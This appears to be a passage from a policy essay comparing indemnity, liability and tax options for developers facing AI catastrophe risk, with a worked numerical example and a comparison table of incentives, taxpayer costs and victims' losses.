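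The state could avoid some of these problems by charging developers without promising to indemnify them. A tax on expected harm would give developers the same reason to be careful, but victims would still depend on Congress for compensation after a catastrophe. Taxpayers already bear the risk, which justifies the tax, but the case for adding indemnity depends on giving victims certainty that they will be compensated.

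### Four options compared

The table compares four options for the developer with $50 billion of assets and a 1 percent yearly risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. Both indemnities cover losses above $50 billion, and the premium accurately reflects the risk. Under silence, the state has a 50 percent chance of paying. In each range, the first figure is for a state that only compensates victims for the $150 billion beyond the developer's assets, and the second is for a state that pays the full $200 billion and also saves the developer.

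| Option | Developer's yearly saving from the safety measures | Taxpayers' average yearly cost | Losses left with victims | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced indemnity | $600 million | zero, after premiums | none | Premium may be wrong or too low |
| Unpriced indemnity | $150 million | $1.5 billion | none | Developers get free cover |
| Full liability without rescue | $150 million | zero | $150 billion | State may not keep its word |
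| Silence | $150 million or $75 million | $750 million or $1 billion | none or $150 billion | Nobody knows who will pay |

Even if the premium reflected only a quarter of any change in risk, the safety measures would save the developer $262.5 million a year. That is more than they would save under any other option, but less than their $400 million cost.

Full liability gives a richer developer a much stronger incentive to take safety measures. The National Memo's *The Big Whine* argues that a company that fears bankruptcy from an AI disaster can shut down its dangerous systems. Under full liability, a developer that could pay the whole $200 billion would save $600 million a year by taking the safety measures, without any official estimate of the risk. Under the unpriced indemnity it would save only $150 million a year, so that indemnity would weaken incentives most for the developers best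 able to pay for their own accidents.
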